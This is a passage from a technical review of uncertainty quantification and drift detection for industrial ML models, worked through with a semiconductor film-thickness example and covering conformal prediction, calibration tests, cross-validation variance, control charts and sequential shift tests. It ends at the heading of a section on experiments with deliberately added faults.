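A straight line fitted between 398 and 402 °C misses the real average by only 0.5 nm in that range, which is hard to notice when individual wafers scatter by 2 nm. At 404 °C the line predicts 107.5 nm, but the real average is 104 nm. With 1,600 wafers in the same proportions, the parameter uncertainty at 404 °C falls to 0.15 nm, and nearly every line drawn from the posterior predicts between 107.2 and 107.8 nm. But the stated 95% interval for a single wafer contains the true thickness only about 60% of the time.

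Flexible networks can represent curves, but Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, dispute the common view that a sufficiently flexible model makes this kind of uncertainty negligible. They show that the argument assumes the inputs include every relevant variable and are measured without error.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested how well existing methods detect such errors. They took real inputs from 13 datasets and generated the outputs artificially, so they could calculate the correct uncertainty. For squared error, this is the sum of the noise, the spread of the curves that could plausibly be true given the data, and the squared gap between the deployed model and the centre of those curves. Most of the 17 methods tracked the spread but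 missed the gap. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct total. In the curved film example, the gap at 404 °C is about 3.5 nm, so it adds about 12.25 nm² to the variance, about three times as much as the noise.

### Combining noise and parameter uncertainty

A prediction interval has to include both the disagreement between plausible models and the noise around each one. Suppose a sampled model predicts a mean thickness μ with a noise variance σ². The average of the squared thickness under that model is σ² + μ². Averaging this over all sampled models and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the total variance:

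total variance = average of σ² + average of μ² − (average of μ)²

The last two terms together are the variance of the models' predictions, so

total variance = average noise variance + variance between models

For example, four sampled versions of the film model might predict 106.5, 106.5, 109.5 and 109.5 nm at 404 °C, with noise variances of 3, 4, 4 and 5 nm². The average noise variance is 4.0 nm² and the variance between their predictions is 2.25 nm². The total variance is 6.25 nm², so the standard deviation is 2.5 nm and the 95% interval is 108 ± 4.9 nm.

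In many processes the noise differs from one operating condition to another. A neural network can learn this if it has a second output for the noise variance and trains on the following loss:

loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

Here y is the measured value. If the average squared error is 4, a predicted variance of 1 gives an average loss of 2.0, and a predicted variance of 16 gives 1.51. The loss is lowest, at 1.19, when the predicted variance is the correct value of 4. The first term raises the loss when the predicted variance is too small, and the logarithm raises it when the variance is too large.

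This loss treats every unexplained difference as noise. If the model's form is wrong, the network learns a larger variance, and the curved film's misfit within the training range would count as scatter. But when a large network memorises its training wafers, its errors on them shrink towards zero, and so does the noise it predicts, although its errors on new wafers stay large.

### Counting sensor noise once

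By the propagation law, the film's sensors contribute a variance of 1.25. Adding this to the 6.25, for a total of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 2.74 nm, would count the sensor noise twice. The engineers calculated the residual variance of 4.0 by comparing laboratory values with predictions from the same noisy thermometer and gauge, so it already includes that noise. Gruber and colleagues derive the general result that the variance of an outcome given an imperfect reading equals its average variance given the true input, plus a term that arises because the reading does not determine the true input. The residual variance of a model fitted to such readings includes both terms.

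An engineer should add sensor variance only if the sensors in use are noisier than those that supplied the training data, and should add only the increase. If the thermometer's noise doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 °C, its contribution to the variance rises from 1.0 to 4.0 nm². Adding the difference of 3.0 nm² to 6.25 nm² gives a standard deviation of 3.04 nm.

Parameter uncertainty also differs from noise in that it does not average out over many products. If the fitted slope is too high, the model overestimates the thickness of every wafer at 404 °C. For the average over 25 such wafers, the variance from independent noise shrinks to 4.0/25 = 0.16, but the parameter variance stays at 2.25, so the prediction error has a standard deviation of 1.55 nm. Treating all 25 errors as independent would give 0.5 nm. The errors are also correlated across recipes, since a slope that is too high makes the model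 underestimate wafers at 396 °C.

### Input and model uncertainty together: polynomial chaos

Adding input uncertainty is correct when the model was trained on clean data, for example from a physical simulation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning-Based Prediction* (Du, 2025) describes a method for this case based on polynomial chaos expansion, which represents an uncertain output as a sum of polynomials in random variables. Du's examples use a Gaussian process in place of a slower engineering calculation. The Gaussian process gives a prediction M(X) and a standard deviation S(X) for any set of inputs X.

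The method first expresses each uncertain input through a standard normal variable, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It represents the model's own error by one more such variable, u, so that

Y = M(X) + u × S(X)

The computer evaluates this formula at a set of chosen points and fits polynomials to the results. Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, u and u² − 1, work well for this because they are uncorrelated with each other. If each polynomial after the first is scaled to a variance of 1, the first coefficient is the mean of the output, and the squares of the other coefficients add up to the output's variance.

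Suppose the film model had learned from a simulation and had a model uncertainty of 1.5 nm at 404 °C. With the same sensor uncertainties as before, the expansion is

thickness = 108 + 1.0u₁ + 0.5u₂ + 1.5u₃

where u₁ is the thermometer's error, u₂ the gauge's and u₃ the model's. The variance is 1.0 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 3.5. The model accounts for 64% of it, the thermometer for 29% and the gauge for 7%, so more simulation runs would help more than a better gauge. The method can also handle curves. The film that was thickest at 400 °C becomes 99.5 − 0.5(u² − 1), which has a mean of 99.5 nm and a standard deviation of 0.71 nm, as the Monte Carlo method found.

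Du tested the method on the strength margin of a drive shaft with five random inputs, including load and material strength. A Monte Carlo run with 100,000 samples gave a standard deviation of 23.45 MPa, and expansions using 13, 80 or 729 points came within 1.3% of that value. The 13-point version uses fewer points than the expansion has coefficients (28), so it relies on the inputs having almost no combined effects, which was true of the shaft. The Gaussian process was trained on 100 points, and its own uncertainty accounted for 12% of the variance. That share was large with 30 training points and negligible with 500. In a second example, heat flow through a copper plate, the share was 11%.

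The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of inputs. A plant model with 57 sensors plus one variable for model error would need 1,770 coefficients for polynomials up to degree two. The method also assumes that the model's uncertainty estimate is correct, so if the Gaussian process is overconfident, the calculated share for the model is too small.

### Testing calibrated uncertainty

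Engineers check a stated uncertainty by comparing predictions with laboratory values not used for fitting. They calculate the share of measured values that fall inside the prediction intervals at several levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%. The average gap between stated and observed coverage is the expected calibration error, and the largest gap is the maximum calibration error.

Testing whether intervals have the stated coverage requires many measurements. With 200 wafers, a perfectly calibrated model's 95% intervals would usually contain between 184 and 196 of the values, so the test could not reliably distinguish 95% coverage from 93%. Good average coverage can also hide poor coverage for some products. If one wafer in ten has a hot recipe, and the intervals contain the true value for 75% of those wafers and 97% of the ordinary ones, overall coverage is still about 95%.

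A calibrated model may not be useful. For example, one that always predicts the plant's average thickness, with an interval as wide as the plant's normal variation, can have perfect coverage. Engineers therefore also compare interval widths, or use a score such as the negative log-likelihood, which is the learned-noise loss above applied to new data. This score is low for accurate, confident predictions and very high for confident errors.

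### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from a model's past errors, without assuming that the noise is normally distributed or that the model is correct. In the simplest version, an engineer fits the model on some of the measured wafers, uses it to predict the rest, and sorts the sizes of the errors from smallest to largest. With n held-back wafers and a permitted miss rate α, the interval extends on each side of a new prediction by the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 held-back wafers and 95% coverage, this is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 5.1 nm, the interval for a new wafer predicted at 108 nm runs from 102.9 to 113.1 nm.

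If the new wafer is of the same kind as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. For a 95% interval, this guarantee holds with any model and at least 19 wafers, although a bad model gives wide intervals.

The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the held-back wafers and the new one is equally likely. A change in the process or a sensor after calibration breaks this condition, and coverage can then fall without warning. Differences between production lots can break it too. If the 99 held-back wafers come from four lots and the new wafer from a fifth, the new wafer may lack characteristics that the 99 share.

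The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 99 wafers, the real coverage typically lies within about two percentage points of 95%. The guarantee does not apply to each recipe separately. An engineer can calibrate each recipe on its own wafers, or divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation so that the intervals widen where predictions are less certain. A plant that measures one wafer in 25 has to process 2,475 wafers to collect 99 measurements, and the engineers cannot use those measurements to fit the model.

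### A diffusion sampler for industrial models

*Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler* (Ma, Le Ny and colleagues, 2026) aims to calibrate uncertainty without extra data, because laboratory values in process plants are already scarce. Its method, DiffUQ, is meant to draw more faithful samples from the posterior. It starts with all the industrial model's parameters at zero and changes them in small random steps. A separate network is trained to push the parameters at each step so that they end up distributed like the posterior. The training penalises strong pushes and final parameters that fit the data and the prior badly. Each run produces one set of parameters for the industrial model, whose noise level is also learned.

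They tested it on two tasks. In the first, a soft sensor estimates the concentration of phenylacetic acid from light spectra in a simulated 100,000-litre penicillin fermenter. They trained the model on 60 batches and tested it on 30 others. In the second, a model estimates the carbon monoxide remaining in a gas stream from 26 continuous measurements, using records from a real ammonia plant. They trained it on the first 80% of the records and tested it on the last 20%. The table shows the average gap between stated and observed coverage, and R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. Each figure is a mean over five training runs, and all methods except the single model used 64 samples.

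| Method | Penicillin: coverage gap (percentage points) | Penicillin: R² | Ammonia: coverage gap (percentage points) | Ammonia: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffUQ | 4.3 | 0.911 | 0.8 | 0.957 |
| Variational inference | 4.9 | 0.909 | 9.1 | 0.935 |
| Ensemble | 6.5 | 0.908 | 2.3 | 0.949 |
| Stein variational gradient descent | 11.1 | 0.813 | 1.3 | 0.952 |
| Single model with learned noise | 13.3 | 0.902 | 3.2 | 0.943 |
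| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.2 | 0.736 | 10.6 | 0.914 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 20.4 | 0.899 | 2.0 | 0.952 |

Stein variational gradient descent moves a group of models towards the posterior while keeping them apart. Langevin dynamics adds noise to ordinary training and saves some of the models it passes through.

DiffUQ had the smallest gap on both tasks, but its lead over variational inference on the penicillin data was small. With only four samples on the ammonia data, Stein variational gradient descent was slightly better calibrated than DiffUQ, though less accurate. The other methods ranked very differently on the two tasks. Variational inference came second on penicillin but second to last on ammonia, where it and dropout were worse than a single model with no parameter uncertainty. An engineer therefore cannot choose a method based on its results on another plant's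 data.

The penicillin gaps may be larger partly because the training batches ran under manual or open-loop control, while the test batches ran under automatic control based on the soft sensor. The comparison deliberately left out a separate calibration step for all methods. A conformal step could reduce the coverage gaps of the weaker methods, but it would require extra laboratory values and would not improve their R².

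### Uncertainty for categories

The GUM deals with quantities, but a category such as "leaking" or "intact" has no standard deviation. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend the GUM to categories. It describes the uncertainty of a classification by the probability of each possible class, and lists five sources of uncertainty: errors in the training data, inputs that cannot fully determine the class, the choice of model, the fitted parameters and errors in the new input.

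A single number can summarise the uncertainty in the predicted probabilities, but its value depends on the measure used. Suppose a monitoring model distinguishes six pump conditions and gives the likeliest one a probability of 50%. In one case, the other five have 10% each. In another, a single alternative has 46% and the rest have 1% each. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most uncertain, a measure based only on the top probability gives 0.60 for both cases. Entropy, which uses all the probabilities, gives 0.84 for the first case and 0.50 for the second, where a technician would have only two likely faults to check.

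Bilson and colleagues recommend passing all the probabilities on to any later calculation. Suppose a pump has a 70% chance of being sound, with 1,000 ± 100 hours of life left, and a 30% chance of leaking, with 200 ± 50 hours left. The expected life is 760 hours with a standard deviation of 377 hours. That standard deviation is larger than the uncertainty for either condition alone, and a pump with about 760 hours left would be unusual.

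Bilson and colleagues applied the framework to two tasks from outside manufacturing. A Bayesian model classified land cover in satellite images and explicitly included four of the five sources of uncertainty. Trained on images from 2020, it misclassified 1.2% of test pixels from the same year and 5.7% from 2021, while its probabilities implied error rates of about 0.6% and 2.3%. Its uncertainty rose when conditions changed, but was too low in both years. The other model, a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout, detected an irregular heartbeat from pulse signals. Its probabilities implied an error rate of about 14%, but the actual rate was 21%. Bilson and colleagues note that dropout leaves out uncertainty about the choice of model and does not explicitly represent errors in the inputs.

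### Can estimates separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty?

In the variance formula, average noise is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and variance between models is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) calls the aleatoric part irreducible, but Yong and Brintrup count sensor noise as aleatoric even though better instruments reduce it. In the film example, up to 1.25 of the noise variance of 4.0 comes from the sensors, and better sensors with a refitted model would remove most of that. The disagreement is therefore about which changes to the plant are allowed when deciding whether uncertainty is reducible.

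Gruber and colleagues show that an unrecorded variable adds to the apparent noise and can also make the model's noise estimate wrong for individual products, even if it is right on average. Suppose the chamber uses gas from two suppliers and the data don't include the supplier. The noise variance is 2 with the first supplier's gas and 6 with the second's, and the model learns the average of 4. Its 95% intervals contain the true value about 99% of the time for the first gas and 89% for the second.

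Even with agreed definitions, the two estimates may not measure separate things. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large 2024 benchmark in which they rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates put the images in the same order. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.985 for a network pretrained on other images, compared with 0.312 for one trained from scratch. Software usually calculates both estimates from the same sampled predictions, so a flaw in the samples affects both.

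The two estimates can be highly correlated and still be correct. If a plant rarely runs hot recipes, and those recipes are also noisier, both kinds of uncertainty should be high for them. Epistemic uncertainty should also be high for inputs unlike the training data, but *Position* (2026) collects several studies in which the aleatoric estimate was better at detecting such inputs. Wizgall and colleagues caution against judging the estimates by this test, since even a perfect epistemic estimate may not be the best detector of unfamiliar inputs. They compared the estimates directly with known answers and found that most methods leave out part of the epistemic uncertainty.

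Different training can make the epistemic and aleatoric estimates more distinct. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each its own part of the network and its own training target. The epistemic part learns to predict the model's reducible errors, and the aleatoric part learns how ambiguous the correct labels are. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. The aleatoric estimate followed the disagreement between human annotators or other ambiguity in the source data, so the method depends on a record of that ambiguity.

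A factory can obtain a similar record by repeating production runs. If it processes 30 pairs of wafers at identical settings, half the average squared difference within a pair estimates the noise variance to within about 26%, without using any model. For the film, the estimate should be near 4.0. If the network's learned noise variance is 8 at the same settings, much of it is probably the model's own error.

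## Theory: how performance changes after deployment and what can be detected

Suppose the plant has now measured so many wafers that the uncertainty in the film model's parameters is negligible. The model's errors still scatter by 2.0 nm because of noise. An engineer who reports that figure as the model's performance can use k-fold validation to estimate how much it would differ on another sample of wafers from the same period. But no way of splitting the existing data can show what the figure will be in a year, because the gauges and the chamber will have aged since the data were collected.

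### The variance of a k-fold score

With 200 measured wafers and five folds, the engineer fits the model five times on 160 wafers and tests it each time on the other 40. If the errors are normally distributed with a mean squared error of 4.0 nm², the score from one fold has a standard deviation of about 0.9 nm². The average of the five scores uses all 200 wafers, so its standard uncertainty is only about 0.4 nm², which gives a root mean squared error of 2.0 ± 0.1 nm. The spread between folds overstates the uncertainty of the overall score by a factor of √5 because each fold tests only 40 wafers.

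Dividing by √5 is only approximately right, because the fold scores are not independent. Any two of the five models share 120 of their 160 training wafers. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, cite a 2004 proof that no formula estimates the variance of a k-fold score without bias for every kind of data. One method that still gives approximate intervals, benchmarked in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), pools the individual errors from all folds and treats them as one sample. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved that intervals of this type become exact for large samples if the fitting procedure is stable, which roughly means that changing one observation barely changes the model.

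O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance into a part due to the sample of data and a part due to the random assignment of observations to folds. K-fold validation tests each wafer once and trains on it k − 1 times, so the variance from fold assignment almost disappears, and using ten folds instead of five makes little difference. Repeated random splits test some wafers more often than others, which adds variance.

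The score also estimates the average performance of models fitted to random samples of 160 wafers, while the plant will probably fit its final model to all 200. *Cross-validation* (2021) found that the score was closer to the average error over many possible training sets than to the error of the models actually fitted. Yong and Brintrup used five folds on 2,205 cycles of their hydraulic rig and report an F1-score of 0.76 ± 0.01 for the accumulator. The F1-score combines missed faults and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. The narrow range applies to more cycles of the same kind, and a worn pump or a replaced sensor could change the score much more.

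### Why randomly mixed folds flatter a model

These results assume that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. But plant data are usually ordered in time, and neighbouring wafers resemble each other.

Suppose residue in the chamber makes the film 0.1 nm thicker every week, and the heater's power consumption also rises as the heater ages. Heater power then indicates roughly when a wafer was processed, so a model built from decision trees can learn a separate thickness offset for each period. If the engineer assigns wafers to folds at random, the training data for a test wafer from week 30 include wafers from weeks 29, 30 and 31. The model has therefore learned the right offset, and its errors scatter by 2.0 nm. After training ends, the trees keep applying the last offset they learned. Twenty weeks later the predictions are 2 nm too low, and the typical error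 is √(2.0² + 2.0²), or 2.8 nm, rather than the 2.0 nm estimated from the random folds.

A test in time order gives a more realistic score. The engineer trains on weeks 1 to 30 and tests on weeks 31 to 40, then trains on weeks 1 to 40 and tests on weeks 41 to 50. If laboratory values arrive two weeks late, the engineer should also leave a two-week gap before each test period, since the deployed model would not have had those values. This method measures only the ageing that occurred during data collection. If nobody replaced a gauge or introduced a new product in those 50 weeks, the score does not measure the effect of such events.

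### Three changes in a running plant

The joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y gives the probability of every combination of readings and film thickness. It is the product of two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

An input shift changes the first factor, p(x), the mix of inputs, and a relation change changes the second, p(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcome. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls these changes virtual drift and real drift, respectively, and distinguishes abrupt changes from incremental ones.

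The model receives the recorded value x*, not the true value x. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the process that generates the true values from the process that records them. When a sensor drifts, the recording process p(x* | x) changes, while p(x) and p(y | x) stay the same. In the recorded data, however, both p(x) and p(y | x) appear to change.

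The table shows the average film under each change, if no controller intervenes.

| Change | Recorded temperature | Predicted film | Real film |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 °C | 100 nm | 100 nm |
| Sensor drift: the thermometer reads 1 °C too high | 401 °C | 102 nm | 100 nm |
| Input shift: the chamber really is 1 °C hotter | 401 °C | 102 nm | 102 nm |
| Relation change: residue makes every film 2 nm thinner | 400 °C | 100 nm | 98 nm |

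Sensor drift and input shift both change the readings, and in the same way, although one causes an error of 2 nm and the other causes none. The relation change does not alter the readings.

If the heater's controller relies on the faulty thermometer, the recorded temperature stays at 400 °C too, while the chamber cools to 399 °C. The only sign is lower heater power, so a monitor needs to track the controller's outputs as well as the sensor readings.

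### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a pure relation change

Any monitor that uses only the inputs computes a function of the readings, so the distribution of its results depends only on the distribution of the readings. If a relation change leaves the distribution of the readings the same, the monitor's results are distributed as before, however much the film thickness changes. Monitoring more wafers or using a more elaborate formula therefore doesn't help detect the change.

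The same argument applies to the model's own outputs. Predictions, uncertainty estimates and the disagreement within an ensemble are calculated from the inputs. Yong and Brintrup suggest using prediction uncertainty as an indicator of accuracy while the true value is unknown. This can work for unfamiliar inputs, but the uncertainty does not rise when residue makes every film thinner without changing the inputs.

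Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this on 1.37 million loans. When he changed the outcomes but not the applicants' data, four monitors of inputs, scores and confidence did not change at all. This result follows from the design of the test, so it confirms the argument but does not show how often such changes occur. In practice, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes often comes with a change in the inputs, and detectors that use no labels depend on this, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out. The paper proposes obtaining the true outcomes for a selected part of the data.

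### Distance from the training data

Distance monitors measure how far a new set of readings lies from the data used for training. The Mahalanobis distance counts this in standard deviations and allows for correlations between sensors. For two inputs that lie a and b standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation r, it is

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the plant usually raises temperature and pressure together, with r = 0.9. A wafer with both readings two standard deviations high has d² = 4.2, which is unremarkable because about 5% of ordinary wafers exceed 6.0. If temperature is two standard deviations high and pressure is two standard deviations low, d² is 80, although each reading would look normal alone. Chip makers use a scaled version of d², the global similarity index, to judge how far to trust a virtual measurement.

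Distance monitors need no laboratory values, so they can use every wafer. If recorded temperatures normally vary independently by 1 °C from wafer to wafer, an average over seven wafers is enough to detect a 1 °C change in most cases. But these monitors indicate worse performance only if unusual inputs come with larger errors. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in operation.

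A detector can also miss a shift that harms the model. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant of the Mahalanobis distance on shifts known to harm a classifier, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms. With 50 new samples, it detected the shift 89% of the time on tissue images from other hospitals, 66% on heart patients and 4% on a newly collected set of photographs. Because 4% is below the false-alarm rate, the distance was useless on the photographs.

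### Residuals, interval misses and the delay before detection

A residual is the prediction minus the laboratory value, here the predicted minus the measured thickness. Both sensor drift and relation changes affect it. If the thermometer reads 1 °C too high, the average residual moves from 0 to 2 nm, while individual residuals still scatter by 2.0 nm around that average.

The number of measurements needed depends on the accepted risk of error. With a one-sided 5% test, the engineer accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is wrong, and watches for errors in one direction only. With 80% power, the test detects a real bias four times out of five. The formula is

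n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 2.0 / 2)² ≈ 6.2

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 5% and 80%, 2.0 is the scatter and 2 is the bias. The result is 6.2, so the test needs seven measured wafers. If one wafer in 25 goes to the laboratory, the plant produces about 175 wafers before the test is complete. Detecting half the bias would take four times as many measurements, about 25 instead of 6.2, and 625 wafers.

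Counting how often the true value falls outside the 95% interval takes longer. The interval extends 3.9 nm on each side of the prediction, and a bias of 2 nm raises the share of misses from 5% to about 17%. Detecting this increase with the same error risks takes about 32 measured wafers, or 800 produced, by the usual approximation. An exact calculation, which accounts for the fact that the number of misses must be whole, gives 39 measured wafers.

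Counting misses is slower because a miss by 0.1 nm counts the same as a miss by 5 nm, and any error inside the interval counts as zero. However, it also reacts to a change in scatter. If the thermometer's noise rises from 0.5 to 1.1 °C, the scatter of the film errors rises from 2.0 to 2.8 nm. The average residual stays at zero, but the share of misses rises to about 16%.

Both methods assume that the laboratory's values are accurate, since a drifting laboratory instrument produces the same alarm as a drifting thermometer. They also assume that the measured wafers are typical and their errors independent. An average residual can also miss a relation change. If each degree now adds 1.5 nm instead of 2, the predictions are 1 nm too high at 402 °C and 1 nm too low at 398 °C, and the errors cancel in the average.

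If the sensor readings trigger an alarm first, the plant can send the next seven wafers to the laboratory instead of waiting for the routine samples. For the faulty thermometer, this would cut the delay from about 175 wafers to about 14, plus the laboratory's turnaround time. A relation change that does not affect the readings never triggers the extra measurements, so the delay stays at about 175 wafers.

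### False alarms and delay

The calculation so far assumes that the engineer knows when the fault might have started and tests once. In a running plant, a monitor checks after every new measurement, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With a two-sided 5% test on accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced checks and 37% after 100.

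Control charts address this by setting the limits for continuous use. The simplest raises an alarm when a single residual is more than three standard deviations (6 nm) from zero. False alarms occur about once in 370 measured wafers, but a 2 nm bias takes about 44 measured wafers to detect on average. A cumulative sum chart keeps a running total instead. After each measured wafer, the software adds the residual to the total, subtracts 1 nm, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. A second total does the same for errors in the other direction. With a bias of 2 nm, one of the totals grows by about 1 nm per measurement.

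The threshold for the total determines both the false alarms and the delay. All figures in the table are averages.

| Alarm threshold | Measured wafers between false alarms | Measured wafers to detect a 2 nm bias | Wafers produced in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nm | 59 | 6.4 | 160 |
| 8 nm | 168 | 8.4 | 210 |
| 10 nm | 465 | 10.4 | 260 |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 10 nm makes false alarms about eight times rarer but delays detection by another 100 wafers. This may be worthwhile if each alarm stops production, but not if each wafer is very expensive. With the 10 nm threshold, the chart takes about 38 measured wafers, or 950 produced, to detect a 1 nm bias.

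The chance of a false alarm depends on the number of monitors as well as the threshold. If a plant runs a separate daily check on each of 57 independent sensors, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will have at least one false alarm on about 44% of days.

### Sequential tests

Sequential tests let an engineer check after every measurement and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) builds on a method that works like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. Each newly measured wafer gets a p-value, which in the simplest version is the share of earlier wafers with larger errors. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 − p after each wafer, which is a bet on low p-values. A p-value of 0.1 raises the stake by 40%, and a p-value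 of 0.9 lowers it by 40%.

Without a change, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bets have no expected gain. By a theorem from 1939, the chance that the stake ever reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. If the alarm is set at 20 times the starting stake, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the plant runs. With the 2 nm bias present from the start, the stake typically grows by about 23% per measured wafer and reaches the alarm level after about 15 measured wafers, or 375 produced. This is about twice the delay of the single test.

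A late fault takes longer to detect because the stake typically shrinks by 4 to 5% per measured wafer while the process is healthy. After 100 such wafers, the stake is down to about 1% of its original value, and the test needs about 20 additional measurements to recover. Prinster and colleagues therefore also use a version that in effect starts a new series of bets at every measurement and adds up the stakes. This version guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms but no longer limits the chance of ever raising one.

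In tests on medical expenses, bicycle hire and superconducting materials, the method detected harmful relation changes after 116 to 190 labelled examples on average, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A sequential test on the intervals' miss rate needed 537 to 803. The difference in the film example, 7 versus 32 measured wafers, is in the same direction. If only one wafer in 25 is measured, even the faster test would take about 2,900 to 4,750 wafers on average to detect a change.

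WATCH runs a second test on the inputs alone to help identify the cause. If the inputs shift, it reweights the earlier errors to match the new inputs. If the new errors still do not fit, it raises an alarm and diagnoses a severe input shift. If the errors change but the inputs do not, it diagnoses a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. A drifting thermometer changes both the readings and the errors, so WATCH would diagnose a severe input shift, and the plant might look for new operating conditions instead of checking the sensor.

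Error-based tests miss some large shifts, as Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) showed in *Conformal Blindness*. In his simulation, the average input moved by 20 standard deviations, and the average outcome moved by exactly the amount the old relation between them predicts. A sequential test based on the true relation did not detect the shift, even though the new data were completely separate from the old. The prediction intervals stayed valid and just as narrow, so missing the shift did not harm the predictions. He suggests adding an input distance to the test for users who still need to know about such shifts.

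### Using unmeasured wafers in a sequential test

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true outcomes with many inputs that have none, much like a plant that measures one wafer in 25. A second model supplies stand-in outcomes for the unmeasured items. In its simplest form, the estimate is

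error rate = stand-in rate on unmeasured items + (true rate − stand-in rate) on measured items

Suppose the plant uses the share of interval misses as its error rate. The stand-in values fall outside the interval for 14% of 600 unmeasured wafers. Among 25 measured wafers, the true values fall outside it four times (16%) and the stand-in values three times (12%). The estimated error rate is therefore 14 + 16 − 12 = 18%. If the stand-in and true values disagree about a miss for only one wafer in 25, the standard uncertainty is about 4 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the measured wafers alone.

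A poor stand-in does not bias the estimate, because the measured items correct it, but it can make the estimate less precise. A stand-in that relies on the same faulty thermometer would do little to help detect the fault. The method relies less on the unmeasured items when they do not help, and its limit on false alarms requires no assumption about the type of shift.

The alarm depends on the average error since deployment, so a long healthy period before a fault delays it. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 17% after 100 healthy weeks, and the plant tolerates an increase of 2 percentage points, the average exceeds the limit only after 20 faulty weeks, even with perfect measurements. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for classification and tested it on images, language models and a telecommunications task, so a plant that predicts thickness would have to adapt it.

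### Estimating accuracy without reference measurements

Some methods estimate the current error using only the inputs and old laboratory values. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, the accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together specify the new relation between inputs and outcomes. No method works for every kind of shift, because the same inputs can occur with different error rates.

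Reweighting assumes that the relation has stayed the same. Suppose 10% of the film plant's reference wafers had a hot recipe, with a mean squared error of 9 nm², and the rest had 4 nm². If half of the wafers are now hot, the estimated error is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5 nm², or a typical error of about 2.5 nm. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, do this for many inputs at once. They divide each input, and the model's prediction, into ten ranges, then choose weights that are as equal as possible while making the old data match the new data in every range. Their estimates had 30 to 70% less error than those of earlier methods. They note that no reweighting method can be expected to work if the old and new relations are incompatible. Reweighting also cannot estimate the error under conditions that the reference data never covered, such as a move to 420 °C.

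Disagreement methods assume that models which fit the old data equally well will diverge where the deployed model fails. Nguyen and colleagues sample many versions of a classifier's last layer and raise an alarm if the largest disagreement with the deployed model is unusually high. With 50 samples, the method detected 99% of the harmful shifts in the tissue images, 74% in the photographs and 69% in the heart data. With ten samples, the figure for the heart data was 38% and varied widely between runs. The method raised few alarms on hospital records from later years, where accuracy had barely fallen. Such methods would miss the thermometer bias in the film example because it shifts every sampled model's prediction by the same 2 nm.

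Leest and colleagues measured how assuming the wrong cause of a change in the data affects performance estimates. Their model predicted which customers would leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, customers really became less active. In the other, a software fault recorded zero activity for half of them, as a dead sensor might. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1-score. The second method, optimal transport, pairs each new record with an old one and assumes that the outcome has not changed.

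| Scenario | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, but did worse than assuming an unchanged F1-score when the assumption was wrong or both changes occurred together.

One proposal is to identify the fault from other evidence and then reproduce it on old data with known outcomes. If a calibration check finds that the film plant's thermometer reads 1 °C too high, an engineer can add 1 °C to the stored temperatures of wafers that the laboratory has already measured and run the model on them again. The typical error rises from 2.0 to 2.8 nm. The 2.8 nm figure estimates the model's current error, and the difference of 0.8 nm is the expected gain from correcting the thermometer. Neither estimate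 requires new laboratory measurements. The engineer cannot do the same for residue on the chamber walls until new measurements show how much thinner the films have become.

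## Experiments with deliberately added faults

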